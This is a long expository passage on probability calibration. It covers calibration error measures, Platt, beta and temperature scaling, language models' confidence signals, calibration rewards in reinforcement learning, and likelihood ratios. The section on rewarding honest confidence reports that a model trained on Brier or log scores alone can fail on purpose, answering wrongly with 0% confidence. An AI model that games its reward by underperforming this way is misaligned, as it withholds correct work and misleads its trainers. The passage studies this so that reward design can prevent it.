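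The true ECE, defined without bins, is actionable. In the threshold decisions described earlier, where a false alarm has loss t and a miss has loss 1 − t, replacing the scores with any function of them reduces the expected loss by at most the ECE. But the ECE isn't testable. Rossellini and colleagues prove that if a procedure guarantees a low ECE for every possible data distribution, its output must nearly always be one of at most n² values, where n is the number of cases, unless the labels contain almost no randomness. So no method with a continuous output, such as logistic regression, can have this guarantee.

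The distance from calibration is the average difference between a classifier's scores and those of the nearest perfectly calibrated classifier. It is testable but not actionable, because a classifier can be very close to calibrated and still lead to bad decisions. If three quarters of all cases are positive, a classifier that scores every case 0.75 is perfectly calibrated. If it instead scores positives 0.749 and negatives 0.751, its distance from calibration is at most 0.001, but someone who acts on scores of 0.75 or above will act on all the negatives and none of the positives. Their expected loss is 0.375, and they could reduce it to zero by acting only on the cases scored 0.749.

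Rossellini and colleagues propose the cutoff calibration error as a compromise. For each interval of scores, it sums label minus score over the cases in that interval and divides by the total number of cases. The cutoff error is the largest absolute value of this figure over all intervals. In the example it is 0.188, from the interval that contains only 0.749, so the measure detects the problem. Rossellini and colleagues prove that a non-decreasing relabelling of the scores can reduce the expected loss at any threshold by at most twice the cutoff error.

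Restricting relabellings to non-decreasing ones is sensible because nobody takes an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate from n cases differs from the true cutoff error by at most (20 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√n. This bound holds for any distribution, but its constant is large. At 95% confidence, 10,000 cases give a margin of 0.22, and a margin of 0.05 takes about 200,000 cases. The actual difference is probably much smaller, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

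Later work tries to drop the restriction. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) shows that the cutoff error can cover arbitrary relabellings only if one raises it to a power of 2/3 or less. Halving the estimation error then takes eight times as many cases, rather than four times as many. The paper proposes a different measure that is testable for every distribution and actionable if users follow a simple response rule. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, and proves that it also has both properties.

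### From a margin to a probability

Support vector machines need repair more than most classifiers, because their training objective discards probabilities. To see why, code the labels as y = 1 and y = −1 and write f for the machine's output. Training minimizes the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf), plus a penalty on complexity. For a case with true probability p and an output between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is

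p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 + f) = 1 + (1 − 2p)f

This is a straight line in f, as with absolute error, so the minimum is always at an end. The best output is 1 whether p is 0.51 or 0.99. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Comment on "Support Vector Machines with Applications"*, conclude that with unlimited data, the outputs indicate only which side of one half the probability is on. If the hinge loss is squared, the best output becomes 2p − 1, which is 0.02 when p is 0.51 and 0.98 when p is 0.99, so p can be calculated from it.

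A support vector machine's output depends only on some of the training cases, called support vectors, and it is faster to use when there are fewer of them. The hinge loss produces fewer than the squared hinge loss. Bartlett and Tewari (2007), in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, work out the trade-off between having few support vectors and being able to estimate probabilities. Suppose the true probability of every case is 0.9 or 0.1. With enough data, 20% of the training cases become support vectors under the hinge loss, compared with all of them under the squared hinge loss. A mixture of one third squared hinge and two thirds hinge gives 40%, but it can only identify probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75. Any loss in the family they study that can identify probabilities over a wider range needs more support vectors.

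Platt (1999) wanted to keep the small number of support vectors and still get probabilities. His method, now known as Platt scaling, trains the machine as usual and then fits an S-shaped curve to its outputs:

p(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−(as + b)))

Only a and b need fitting, usually by minimizing the log loss on held-out cases. The curve is exactly right if the outputs for positives and for negatives both follow normal distributions with the same variance. For example, the log odds are 2s if the mean is 1 for positives and −1 for negatives, the standard deviation is 1, and the classes are equally common. An output of 0.5 then corresponds to a 73% probability that the case is positive. If only one case in ten is positive, b falls by ln 9, and the same output corresponds to 23%.

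To avoid extreme results, the fit also replaces the labels with milder targets. With N₊ positives, each has a target of (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) instead of 1, which is 0.9 for eight positives. The estimate from a flat prior uses the same formula.

Platt scaling can recover C(s) but not the true probability of each case. With limited data and a complexity penalty, a support vector machine's outputs still vary with p, so Platt scaling can usually recover some useful information. But if the machine produced the ideal outputs for the hinge loss, cases with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 would all have the output 1. If they were equally common, the best report would be 0.75 for all of them, with a grouping loss of 0.24², or about 0.058. For this reason, Bartlett and colleagues doubt that a support vector machine is a suitable starting point for estimating probabilities.

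The S-shaped curve suits scores that cluster too close to the middle. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that it fits overconfident probabilities badly and distorts probabilities that were already calibrated, because no choice of a and b makes p(s) equal to s. Beta calibration avoids this by setting the log odds to a ln s − b ln(1 − s) + c, which leaves the probabilities unchanged when a = b = 1 and c = 0.

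### Temperature scaling and the history of neural networks

Temperature scaling divides a neural network's logits by a single number, the temperature T, before applying the softmax function. Setting T = 2 undoes the doubling of logits in the first section and brings the probability of 0.98 back to 0.88. The best T minimizes the log loss on held-out cases. With two classes, temperature scaling is beta calibration with a = b = 1/T and c = 0.

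Temperature scaling has a single parameter, so it can hardly overfit, and it doesn't change accuracy because the largest probability stays the largest. But with two classes, a probability above 0.5 remains above 0.5 at every temperature. All the forecasts for the 87 conjectures were at least 0.5, so temperature scaling could never have brought their Brier score below 0.25. Platt scaling could have brought it close to 0.093, the score for always reporting the base rate, because its constant b can shift every forecast downwards.

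Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling in their 2017 study of overconfident networks. They also noticed that during training, the log loss on new data starts to worsen before accuracy does. Berta and colleagues describe how this typically happens. Once a network can separate the training cases almost perfectly, it can lower its training loss further by becoming more confident. New cases are harder to separate, so the same confidence is too high for them.

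This explanation fits what has changed since then. Large models that see each training example only once have less opportunity to overfit and are often well calibrated. Fine-tuning usually makes several passes over a smaller data set, and according to research that Berta and colleagues cite, it tends to make calibrated models miscalibrated again. Repeated passes over the same data therefore still cause the miscalibration that Guo and colleagues found.

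### A comparison on 21 classifiers

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested five repair methods on 21 classifiers and 30 two-class data sets, all tables of features like those in medical or financial records. They split each data set into five parts and tested on each part once, fitting the repair methods to cases held out from the other four.

Venn–Abers prediction fits two isotonic regressions for each new case, one with the case labeled positive and one with it labeled negative. Suppose a ninth case, with a score of 0.95, joins the eight in the earlier example. If we label it positive, its estimate is p₁ = 1. If we label it negative, isotonic regression pools it with the two cases just below it, and its estimate is p₀ = 2/3. The usual formula, p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), combines these into 0.75, whereas plain isotonic regression would report 1.

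| Method | Average change in log loss | Runs with better log loss | Average change in Brier score | Runs with better Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% | −4.1% | 54.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% | −3.9% | 57.5% |
| Isotonic regression | slight increase | — | −3.7% | 52.5% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% | smaller decrease | — |

The fifth method, a recent package called Pearsonify, made the log loss much worse. Isotonic regression improved the Brier score but not the log loss, probably because it outputs probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. Platt scaling lowered the log loss by almost 10% on average but helped in only half the runs, so the average must come from large gains for some badly calibrated classifiers.

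The strongest classifiers seldom benefited from repair. TabICL, a pretrained network for tabular data, had the best average rank on log loss and usually did better without repair. So did CatBoost, which combines decision trees, and the explainable boosting machine. But holding out cases for the repair left fewer for training the classifier, and Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the smaller training set from that of the repair itself. A fair test would also train the unrepaired classifier on the smaller set.

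They also ranked the unrepaired classifiers by a binned measure of calibration, and the one that always reports the base rate came first.

### When a repair destroys discrimination

Histogram binning, the simplest repair, sorts held-out cases into bins by score and replaces each new score with the fraction of held-out cases in its bin that were positive. Gupta and Ramdas recommended it for problems with many classes, applied to each class separately. They advised against the usual last step of rescaling the new probabilities to add up to one, because skipping it gave much lower class-wise calibration errors.

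Resin reanalysed their predictions from seven image networks with a CORP decomposition for each class. These are the averages for CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes. All figures except accuracy are Brier score terms per class, multiplied by 100, and the uncertainty term is 9:

| Method | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.063 | 8.282 | 0.781 | 95.1% |
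| Histogram binning | 0.009 | 7.177 | 1.832 | 89.0% |
| Histogram binning, rescaled | 0.070 | 7.833 | 1.237 | 89.0% |
| Isotonic | 0.027 | 8.248 | 0.779 | 95.0% |
| Isotonic, rescaled | 0.047 | 8.277 | 0.770 | 95.0% |
| Smoothed isotonic | 0.051 | 8.282 | 0.769 | 95.0% |
| Smoothed isotonic, rescaled | 0.047 | 8.283 | 0.764 | 95.0% |

Histogram binning removed six sevenths of the miscalibration, as Gupta and Ramdas had found. But it improved calibration by only 0.054 and reduced discrimination by 1.105, about twenty times as much. The Brier score and the number of misclassified images both more than doubled. Rescaling recovered over half of the lost discrimination, but it can't change which class has the highest probability, so accuracy stayed at 89%.

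On CIFAR-100, binning reduced discrimination from 0.702 to 0.128 and raised the Brier score from 0.327 to 0.865. Bins with equal numbers of cases would explain this. Each of the 100 classes contains only 1% of the images, while the top bin of 14 equally filled bins holds about 7%. Even if that bin contained every member of a class, the highest probability the method could report would be 14%. Discrimination could then be at most 0.13, however good the network was. An image might also fall into the top bin for several classes, which would then receive nearly equal probabilities, and the network's original ranking of those classes would be lost.

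Isotonic regression does less harm because its bins adapt to the data, but it still gives every score in a bin the same probability. The smoothed version draws straight lines between the middles of the bins, so different scores mostly stay different. With rescaling, it had the best Brier score on both data sets, 0.764 and 0.320, and lost no discrimination, but it improved on the unrepaired networks by only about 2%. There was little miscalibration to remove, so a careless repair could worsen the predictions far more than a good one could improve them.

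### Refining first and calibrating afterwards

If calibration is easy to repair after training and discrimination isn't, it makes sense to concentrate on discrimination during training. Developers often train a network for many passes over the data and keep the version with the lowest loss on held-out validation cases. Berta and colleagues show that this is often the wrong version, because the validation loss is the sum of miscalibration and refinement, which usually reach their minimums at different times.

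Suppose that after 40 passes the loss is 0.20, made up of 0.18 for refinement and 0.02 for miscalibration. After 80 passes it is 0.22, with 0.16 for refinement and 0.06 for miscalibration. The usual rule keeps the earlier version, and perfect recalibration then reduces its loss to 0.18. Recalibrating the later version instead would reduce the loss to 0.16.

Berta and colleagues therefore propose applying temperature scaling after every pass and keeping the version with the lowest validation loss after scaling. The scaling adds little computation because the log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so the best temperature can be found by repeatedly halving an interval.

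They also analyse a simple case that shows why there are two minimums. The two classes are equally common, the features in each class are normally distributed with the same covariance, and the classifier is linear. The direction of its weight vector determines how well it separates the classes, while the length determines how confident its probabilities are. For any direction that is better than chance, one length makes the classifier perfectly calibrated. Temperature scaling changes only the length, so it can remove all the miscalibration without affecting refinement. Training does not ensure that the length is right when the direction is best.

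The image experiments used two kinds of network, each trained ten times on each of three data sets. Choosing the version of a network by its loss after temperature scaling gave a lower final log loss than choosing by the raw loss and scaling afterwards. It also did so more consistently than choosing by accuracy. The tabular experiments used three kinds of classifier on 196 data sets. The rule helped on most of the 65 with at least 10,000 cases, but the results were noisier and less clear on the smaller ones. The same validation cases are used to choose the settings, decide when to stop training and recalibrate, so when there are few of them, chance has more influence on every choice.

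## Language models' confidence in their own answers

We can treat each answer a language model gives as a case to classify. The label is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the score is the model's confidence in the answer, and the base rate is the model's accuracy on the set of questions.

Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't change the weather, a language model produces both the answer and the confidence in it. It could make its confidence perfectly accurate by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting 0%, and this is a problem in training.

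### Four sources of confidence

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each one. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording, which is not the probability that the answer is right. If a model is sure the answer is Paris but is equally likely to write "Paris" and "It's Paris", each wording gets about half the probability. Longer answers also get smaller products, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning usually settles the answer, so the answer's tokens have high probabilities whether it is right or wrong.

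The simplest method is to ask the model for a numerical confidence along with its answer. A variant is to show the model its answer in a separate request and ask how likely that answer is to be correct.

To measure confidence by agreement, one asks the model the same question several times with some randomness in the output, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and uses each group's share of the answers as the confidence in that answer. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and the method assigns high confidence to a mistake that the model makes repeatedly.

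The fourth method uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's hidden state whether an answer is right. The hidden state is the long list of numbers that the network computes at each token, and the probe is often a logistic regression. The method requires many graded answers and access to the hidden state, which companies that sell the use of their models often don't provide.

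### A low ECE with little information

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several of these signals on one model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. They tested it on 10,705 questions, of which 98.5% came from SQuAD, a benchmark that supplies a passage containing the answer. The model got 81% right. The last column of the table shows how many answers one could accept without human review if 95% of the accepted answers had to be right:

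| Signal | ECE | Miscalibration | Discrimination | AUC | Brier score | Brier score after Platt scaling | Accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0% |
| Separate request to grade the answer | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.5% |
| Token probabilities | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 15% |
| Probe | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 62% |

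Choosing by ECE would favor the stated number over the probe, even though the stated number had the lowest discrimination of all. It took only eight different values across more than 10,000 answers, and its ECE was low because those values were mostly close to the model's overall accuracy. The probe discriminated more than five times as well, and Platt scaling cut its ECE from 0.22 to 0.006. After recalibration, the differences in Brier score came mainly from discrimination, and the probe had the best score.

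One of the two known causes of the probe's poor calibration is the weighting of its training answers. Three quarters of the answers were right, and Alves and Vermeersch gave each of these a third of the weight of a wrong answer, so that the two classes counted equally, as if the base rate were 50%. With these weights, the best prediction has a third of the true odds. An answer with a 90% chance of being right has odds of 9 to 1, but the probe learns to output 3 to 1, or 75%.

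The other cause was the grading. Each training question had one reference answer, while the test questions had 1.7 on average, so the grader accepted more answers in the test. Regrading the test with one reference per question reduced the probe's miscalibration by about half, to 0.03. The weights presumably account for most of the rest.

The token figures cover only the tokens of the short answer. Averaging over everything the model wrote, including formatting and a longer explanation, lowered the AUC from 0.80 to 0.64.

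The comparison between the probe and the stated number isn't quite fair, because the probe was trained on about 75,000 graded answers and the stated number had no training. Alves and Vermeersch also trained classifiers on only the text of the passage, question and answer, and these reached an AUC of 0.80, about halfway between the AUCs of the separate grading request and the probe. So a good part of the probe's advantage could come from its training rather than from information in the hidden state that the model can't express.

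On six question sets that the probe had not trained on, it still had the best average AUC, 0.82, but the share of answers one could accept at 95% accuracy fell from 62% to 21%. On the 164 test questions that didn't come from SQuAD, the probe and the grading request performed too similarly to rank. The model has only 2 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so its stated numbers are weak evidence of what larger models can do.

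Probes can be well calibrated. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on a trivia benchmark. For both models, the probes had better ECE, Brier score and AUC than the models' stated confidence on that benchmark and three others. Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.18 on the benchmark where the model got 73% right and 0.66 on the one where it got 7% right. A model that habitually states high confidence looks well calibrated only when the questions are easy. The probe's ECE on the same two benchmarks was 0.015 and 0.075.

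Xi and colleagues also found that the probes mostly detect which questions the model can answer. Among answers to the same question, the AUC was only about 0.65, and picking the answer with the highest probe score was hardly better than a majority vote. Alves and Vermeersch graded one answer per question, so their AUC of 0.88 may also largely reflect the difficulty of the questions.

### A preregistered comparison

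Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, fixed their hypotheses and criteria before running the main experiment. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six sets of factual and mathematical questions. They predicted that agreement among ten answers would have the lowest ECE, followed by a probe and then stated confidence. The prediction failed. The three ECEs were 0.043, 0.037 and 0.036, and the 95% interval for the difference between the lowest and the highest included zero.

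These figures came from partly different questions for each signal. For 842 questions all three signals were available:

| Signal | ECE | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had twice the discrimination of stated confidence and the best Brier score, although its ECE was now the worst of the three. The 842 questions cover only 10 of the 30 combinations of model and question set, and Ghosh and colleagues give no interval for that twofold ratio. The probe was also at a disadvantage because they had trained it to predict whether the model's answers would disagree, not whether the answers would be right.

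The stated confidence in this table comes from the models' choices among five phrases, from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers turned into probabilities and recalibrated for each model and question set. This may have made the stated confidence look better than it was, because recalibrating each set separately gives higher numbers to easy sets than to hard ones, even if the model's own words contain no information. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100 instead, 87% of the responses were 90 or higher, but the models got only 28% of the 842 questions right.

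The model's stated confidence depended heavily on how it was asked. The rank correlation between confidence given as a number and confidence given as a phrase was only 0.13. In a third format, the model could answer for 1 point if right and −2 if wrong, or pass for 0. Answering has a higher expected score than passing if the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that is 90% confident should answer. Yet the model passed in 27% of the cases where it had stated a confidence of 90% or more. It is hard to argue that the three formats all measure one underlying belief.

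### ConfidenceBench

Results for larger commercial models usually concern stated confidence, since outsiders can't read the models' hidden states. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions are about physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up if someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. A quarter require exact calculation, and a quarter ask for a particular word from a well-known book. The rest ask for practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

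Each model chose one of four options and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that its choice was right. The researchers ran every model three times and averaged the results. If a model refused to answer, they recorded a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving out refusals would have favoured models that refuse hard questions. One human volunteer took the same test with internet access and a minute per question.

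| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Guessing at random and stating 25% | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence honestly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe the Brier score as a measure of calibration and conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. That conclusion is weakly supported, because the two leading scores are equal to three decimals and the Brier score also depends on accuracy and discrimination.

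Decomposing the top three's scores shows that the volunteer knew less than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemini got 82.7% right, so always stating 83% confidence would have scored 0.143, and its actual confidence improved on that by 28%. The volunteer got about 70% right, so always stating 70% would have scored about 0.21, and the volunteer's actual confidence improved on that by about half. (The paper gives the volunteer's accuracy as 70.5%, but its figures for the four categories average 66%. The improvement is about half either way.)

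For the same reason, the finding that larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones in the same family doesn't show that they are better calibrated. They might simply get more answers right.

All 15 models are from the GPT-5, Claude 4 or Gemini 2.5 to 3.1 generations. *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, a small personal project, includes a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, and found it better calibrated than Sonnet 4.6. It also found that ECE alone would have ranked the much older GPT-4o first, because its nearly constant confidence happened to match its nearly constant accuracy. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts for the 87 conjectures suggest that a newer model can still be very overconfident, at least about hard problems it has not yet attempted.

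### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of response that received a high reward more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

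Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from this reward. With y = 1 for a right answer, y = 0 for a wrong one and q for the stated confidence, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

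For any answer, the expected reward is therefore highest when the stated confidence q equals p. That reward is p², so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately.

Other combinations of correctness and a proper scoring rule can fail. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states 0% earns a reward of 0 under every rule in this table. The other columns show the expected reward for a genuine attempt with honest confidence:

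| Reward | 30% chance of being right | 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.21 | −0.24 |
| Log score alone | −0.61 | −0.67 |
| Correctness and log score | −0.31 | −0.07 |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0.36 |

Wherever the figure is negative, the model does better by failing on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues showed that this happens in practice in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on four sets of questions. When the reward was the Brier or log score alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four. When the reward combines correctness with twice the Brier score, failing on purpose increases the expected reward only if the chance of being right is below 50%. On a set of reading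 questions, accuracy under this combined reward was 53% on the easy questions and 10% on the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% for training on correctness alone. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Accuracy collapsed completely on one set of mathematics problems and hardly changed on another. RLCR's reward did not cause a collapse on any of the four sets.

Tan and colleagues also prove that, in general, a proper reward never favours failing on purpose if a right answer with confidence near 0 earns at least as much as a wrong answer with the same confidence. The expected reward for honesty is a convex function of p, and its slope at p = 0 is the difference between those two rewards. If that slope isn't negative, convexity ensures that the expected reward never falls as p increases.

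RLCR only just meets this condition, because both of those rewards are 0. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which concerns models that use tools such as web search, criticizes this and tries weighting the Brier penalty by one third. The difference matters most for hard problems. Raising the chance of success from 0 to 10% increases the expected reward by only 0.01 under RLCR, compared with 0.07 under the reduced penalty and 0.10 when only correctness is rewarded.

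### What the training changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed to create uncertainty. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other benchmarks:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions, correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Similar questions, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
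| Other benchmarks, correctness reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Other benchmarks, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the correctness reward, the ECE and the Brier score both equal the error rate and the AUC is 0.50, exactly as if the model had claimed to be certain every time. Always stating 63% confidence would have lowered the Brier score on the similar questions from 0.37 to 0.23. RLCR lowered it to 0.21, so most of the improvement required only learning the base rate. Its AUC of 0.69 shows that the model also learned something about individual answers.

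The same was true, more strongly, of an AI agent with 7 billion parameters in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026). Training with rewards based on the Brier score cut its ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 and its Brier score from 0.25 to about 0.05. But only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts, so always predicting a 5.7% chance of success would also have given a Brier score of about 0.05. For predictions made early in a task, the AUC rose by between 0.05 and 0.10.

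### Problems that remain

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar benchmarks is still high, and Damani and colleagues note that their model sometimes gives high confidence to several contradictory answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, offer an explanation for some of the remaining error. Before this training, models almost always output one of a few high confidence values, and fewer than 5% of responses have a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can reward only the values a model outputs, so a model that almost never outputs 30% is rarely rewarded for it, even when 30% would have earned more.

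After RLCR, Qwen3-8B still used few confidence values. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower. The paper reports that the AUC did not rise during training. Yet across its eight mathematics benchmarks the AUC was 0.72 before RLCR and 0.82 after, so the model must have learned to distinguish correct from incorrect answers somewhat better.

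Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on its own responses before reinforcement learning, with the confidence in each response replaced by a target. The target is the average of two numbers: the share of 50 attempts at the question that were correct, and the correctness (0 or 1) of that particular response. They use the same number of responses for each target value so that the training covers the whole scale. With this step, RLCR's ECE on unfamiliar benchmarks fell from 0.31 to 0.18. Xi and colleagues skipped reinforcement learning and fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to state their probe's scores, which lowered its ECE on unfamiliar benchmarks from 0.54 to 0.11.

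Researchers disagree about whether RLCR reduces accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove that for an overconfident model, the change that raises accuracy fastest also worsens calibration. If the model tends to be more confident in its right answers, making those answers more frequent also raises its average confidence. This is consistent with the proof for RLCR, which concerns the best possible model, not the path training takes to reach it. Their own method applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the confidence. On Qwen3-8B, it matched the accuracy of ordinary training and outperformed RLCR by 4.3%. But Wang and colleagues trained the same model and found no loss of accuracy. RLCR scored 65.3% on their mathematics benchmarks, compared with 64.2% for ordinary training. Whether RLCR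 reduces accuracy probably depends on details of the training.

A single confidence may also have to represent two quantities, the model's chance of answering a question correctly and the chance that a particular answer is right. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) has the model state the first before it reasons and the second after it answers. It scores the first against the share of attempts at the question that succeed, and the second against whether the answer is right. The two can differ and both be calibrated. On a mathematics benchmark, its 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE 52.5% lower than that of the best single-confidence method, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best.

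Well-calibrated probabilities can still be inconsistent with each other. Anyone born in Paris was born in France, so a model should be at least as confident that a person was born in France as that they were born in Paris. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* (2026) reports that models that appeared well calibrated gave the implied claim lower confidence 31% of the time, and that common ways of reducing calibration error left these violations unchanged. A Brier reward scores each answer separately, so it doesn't directly penalize contradictions between answers. The paper also describes a training penalty for sets of probabilities that would guarantee a profit to someone betting against them. Models trained with this penalty were more consistent than models fine-tuned with the Brier score.

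## Reporting evidence without a base rate: likelihood ratios

As the mammography example showed, a calibrated probability has its population's base rate built in. Someone who works with a different population can remove it by dividing the classifier's odds by the base-rate odds, which leaves the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = [q / (1 − q)] / [π / (1 − π)]

If the neural network whose logits of 2 and 0 gave a probability of 0.88 is calibrated on data in which half the cases are positive, the base-rate odds are 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio equals the classifier's odds, e² or about 7.4. In a population where only 1% of cases are positive, the odds start at 1 to 99. Multiplying by 7.4 gives 7.4 to 99, a probability of 6.9%. Anyone with another base rate can multiply their own starting odds by 7.4 in the same way.

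The problem often arises from the way researchers collect data. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, gives the example of case-control studies, in which researchers choose how many people with and without a disease to recruit. A classifier trained on such data learns the base rate that the researchers chose.

The likelihood ratio is the classifier's odds divided by the base-rate odds that training effectively used, which can differ from the odds of a positive in the data. For the language-model probe in the previous section, weighting made the base rate 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, although three quarters of the answers were right. The probe's odds of 3 to 1 are therefore already a likelihood ratio, and multiplying them by the true base-rate odds of 3 to 1 gives the correct 9 to 1.

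If nobody knows the new base rate, we can estimate it from unlabelled cases. Suppose a test flags 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, and it flags 26% of the patients in a new clinic. The base rate there must be 10%, because 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

### When the adjustment fails

These calculations assume that the score has the same distribution within each class in both populations. Positives may become rarer, but the fraction of positives that get high scores must stay the same, and so must the fraction of negatives that do.

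A change in the mix of cases within a class breaks this assumption. Suppose a classifier gives a high score to 90% of large tumours, 30% of small ones and 10% of healthy women. If half the tumours in the training data are large, 60% of all tumours get a high score, and the likelihood ratio is 6. If only a tenth of the tumours in a screening programme are large, the share with a high score drops to 36% and the ratio to 3.6. With a base rate of 1%, someone who used the old ratio would report a 5.7% probability of a tumour after a high score, when the correct probability is 3.5%. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes using unlabelled cases to adapt the classifier's outputs, assuming that only the shares of the subclasses have changed.

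The adjustment can even make a correct probability wrong. Suppose that 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers get a disease in every town, and a classifier reports exactly these figures. In a town where half the people smoke, the base rate is 12.5% and the likelihood ratio for smoking is 1.75. In a town where 10% smoke, the base rate is 6.5%, and combining it with a ratio of 1.75 gives smokers a risk of 10.8%, although their risk is still 20%. The base rate is lower in the second town because fewer people smoke, which also changes the share of smokers among the sick and among the healthy, and therefore the likelihood ratio. The adjustment works when a disease becomes rarer but produces the same symptoms.

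### Weight of evidence

Likelihood ratios from separate pieces of evidence can be multiplied. Alan Turing did this in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a paper from the Second World War that appeared online in 2015. In one example, he calculates the probability that a man died of heart failure. Two thirds of men who die of heart failure die in bed, compared with a quarter of men who die of other causes, so learning that the man died in bed gives a likelihood ratio of 8/3. Two other facts give ratios of 2.4 and 10, and the product of all three is 64. The odds before the evidence were 1 to 4, so they become 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

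Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying. Turing measured evidence in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor, so that one deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26. The man's death in bed is worth 4.3 decibans. I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Turing during the war, called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence:

W = ln [P(evidence | Y = 1) / P(evidence | Y = 0)]

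log odds after = log odds before + W

In *Weight of Evidence*, Good judged the topic almost as important as probability itself.

Adding weights is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent within each class, as Turing assumed they were. If two programs examine the same mammogram and each reports a ratio of 7.4, the combined ratio is probably well below the product, about 55, because both may have reacted to the same shadow.

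### Calibrated likelihood ratios

A classifier's reported ratio R is only an estimate, and it can be wrong in the same way as a probability. It is calibrated if, for every value r that the classifier reports,

P(R = r | Y = 1) / P(R = r | Y = 0) = r

The signal-detection theorist Birdsall stated in 1973 that "the likelihood ratio of the likelihood ratio is the likelihood ratio." A reported ratio of 20, for example, must be 20 times as common among positives as among negatives.

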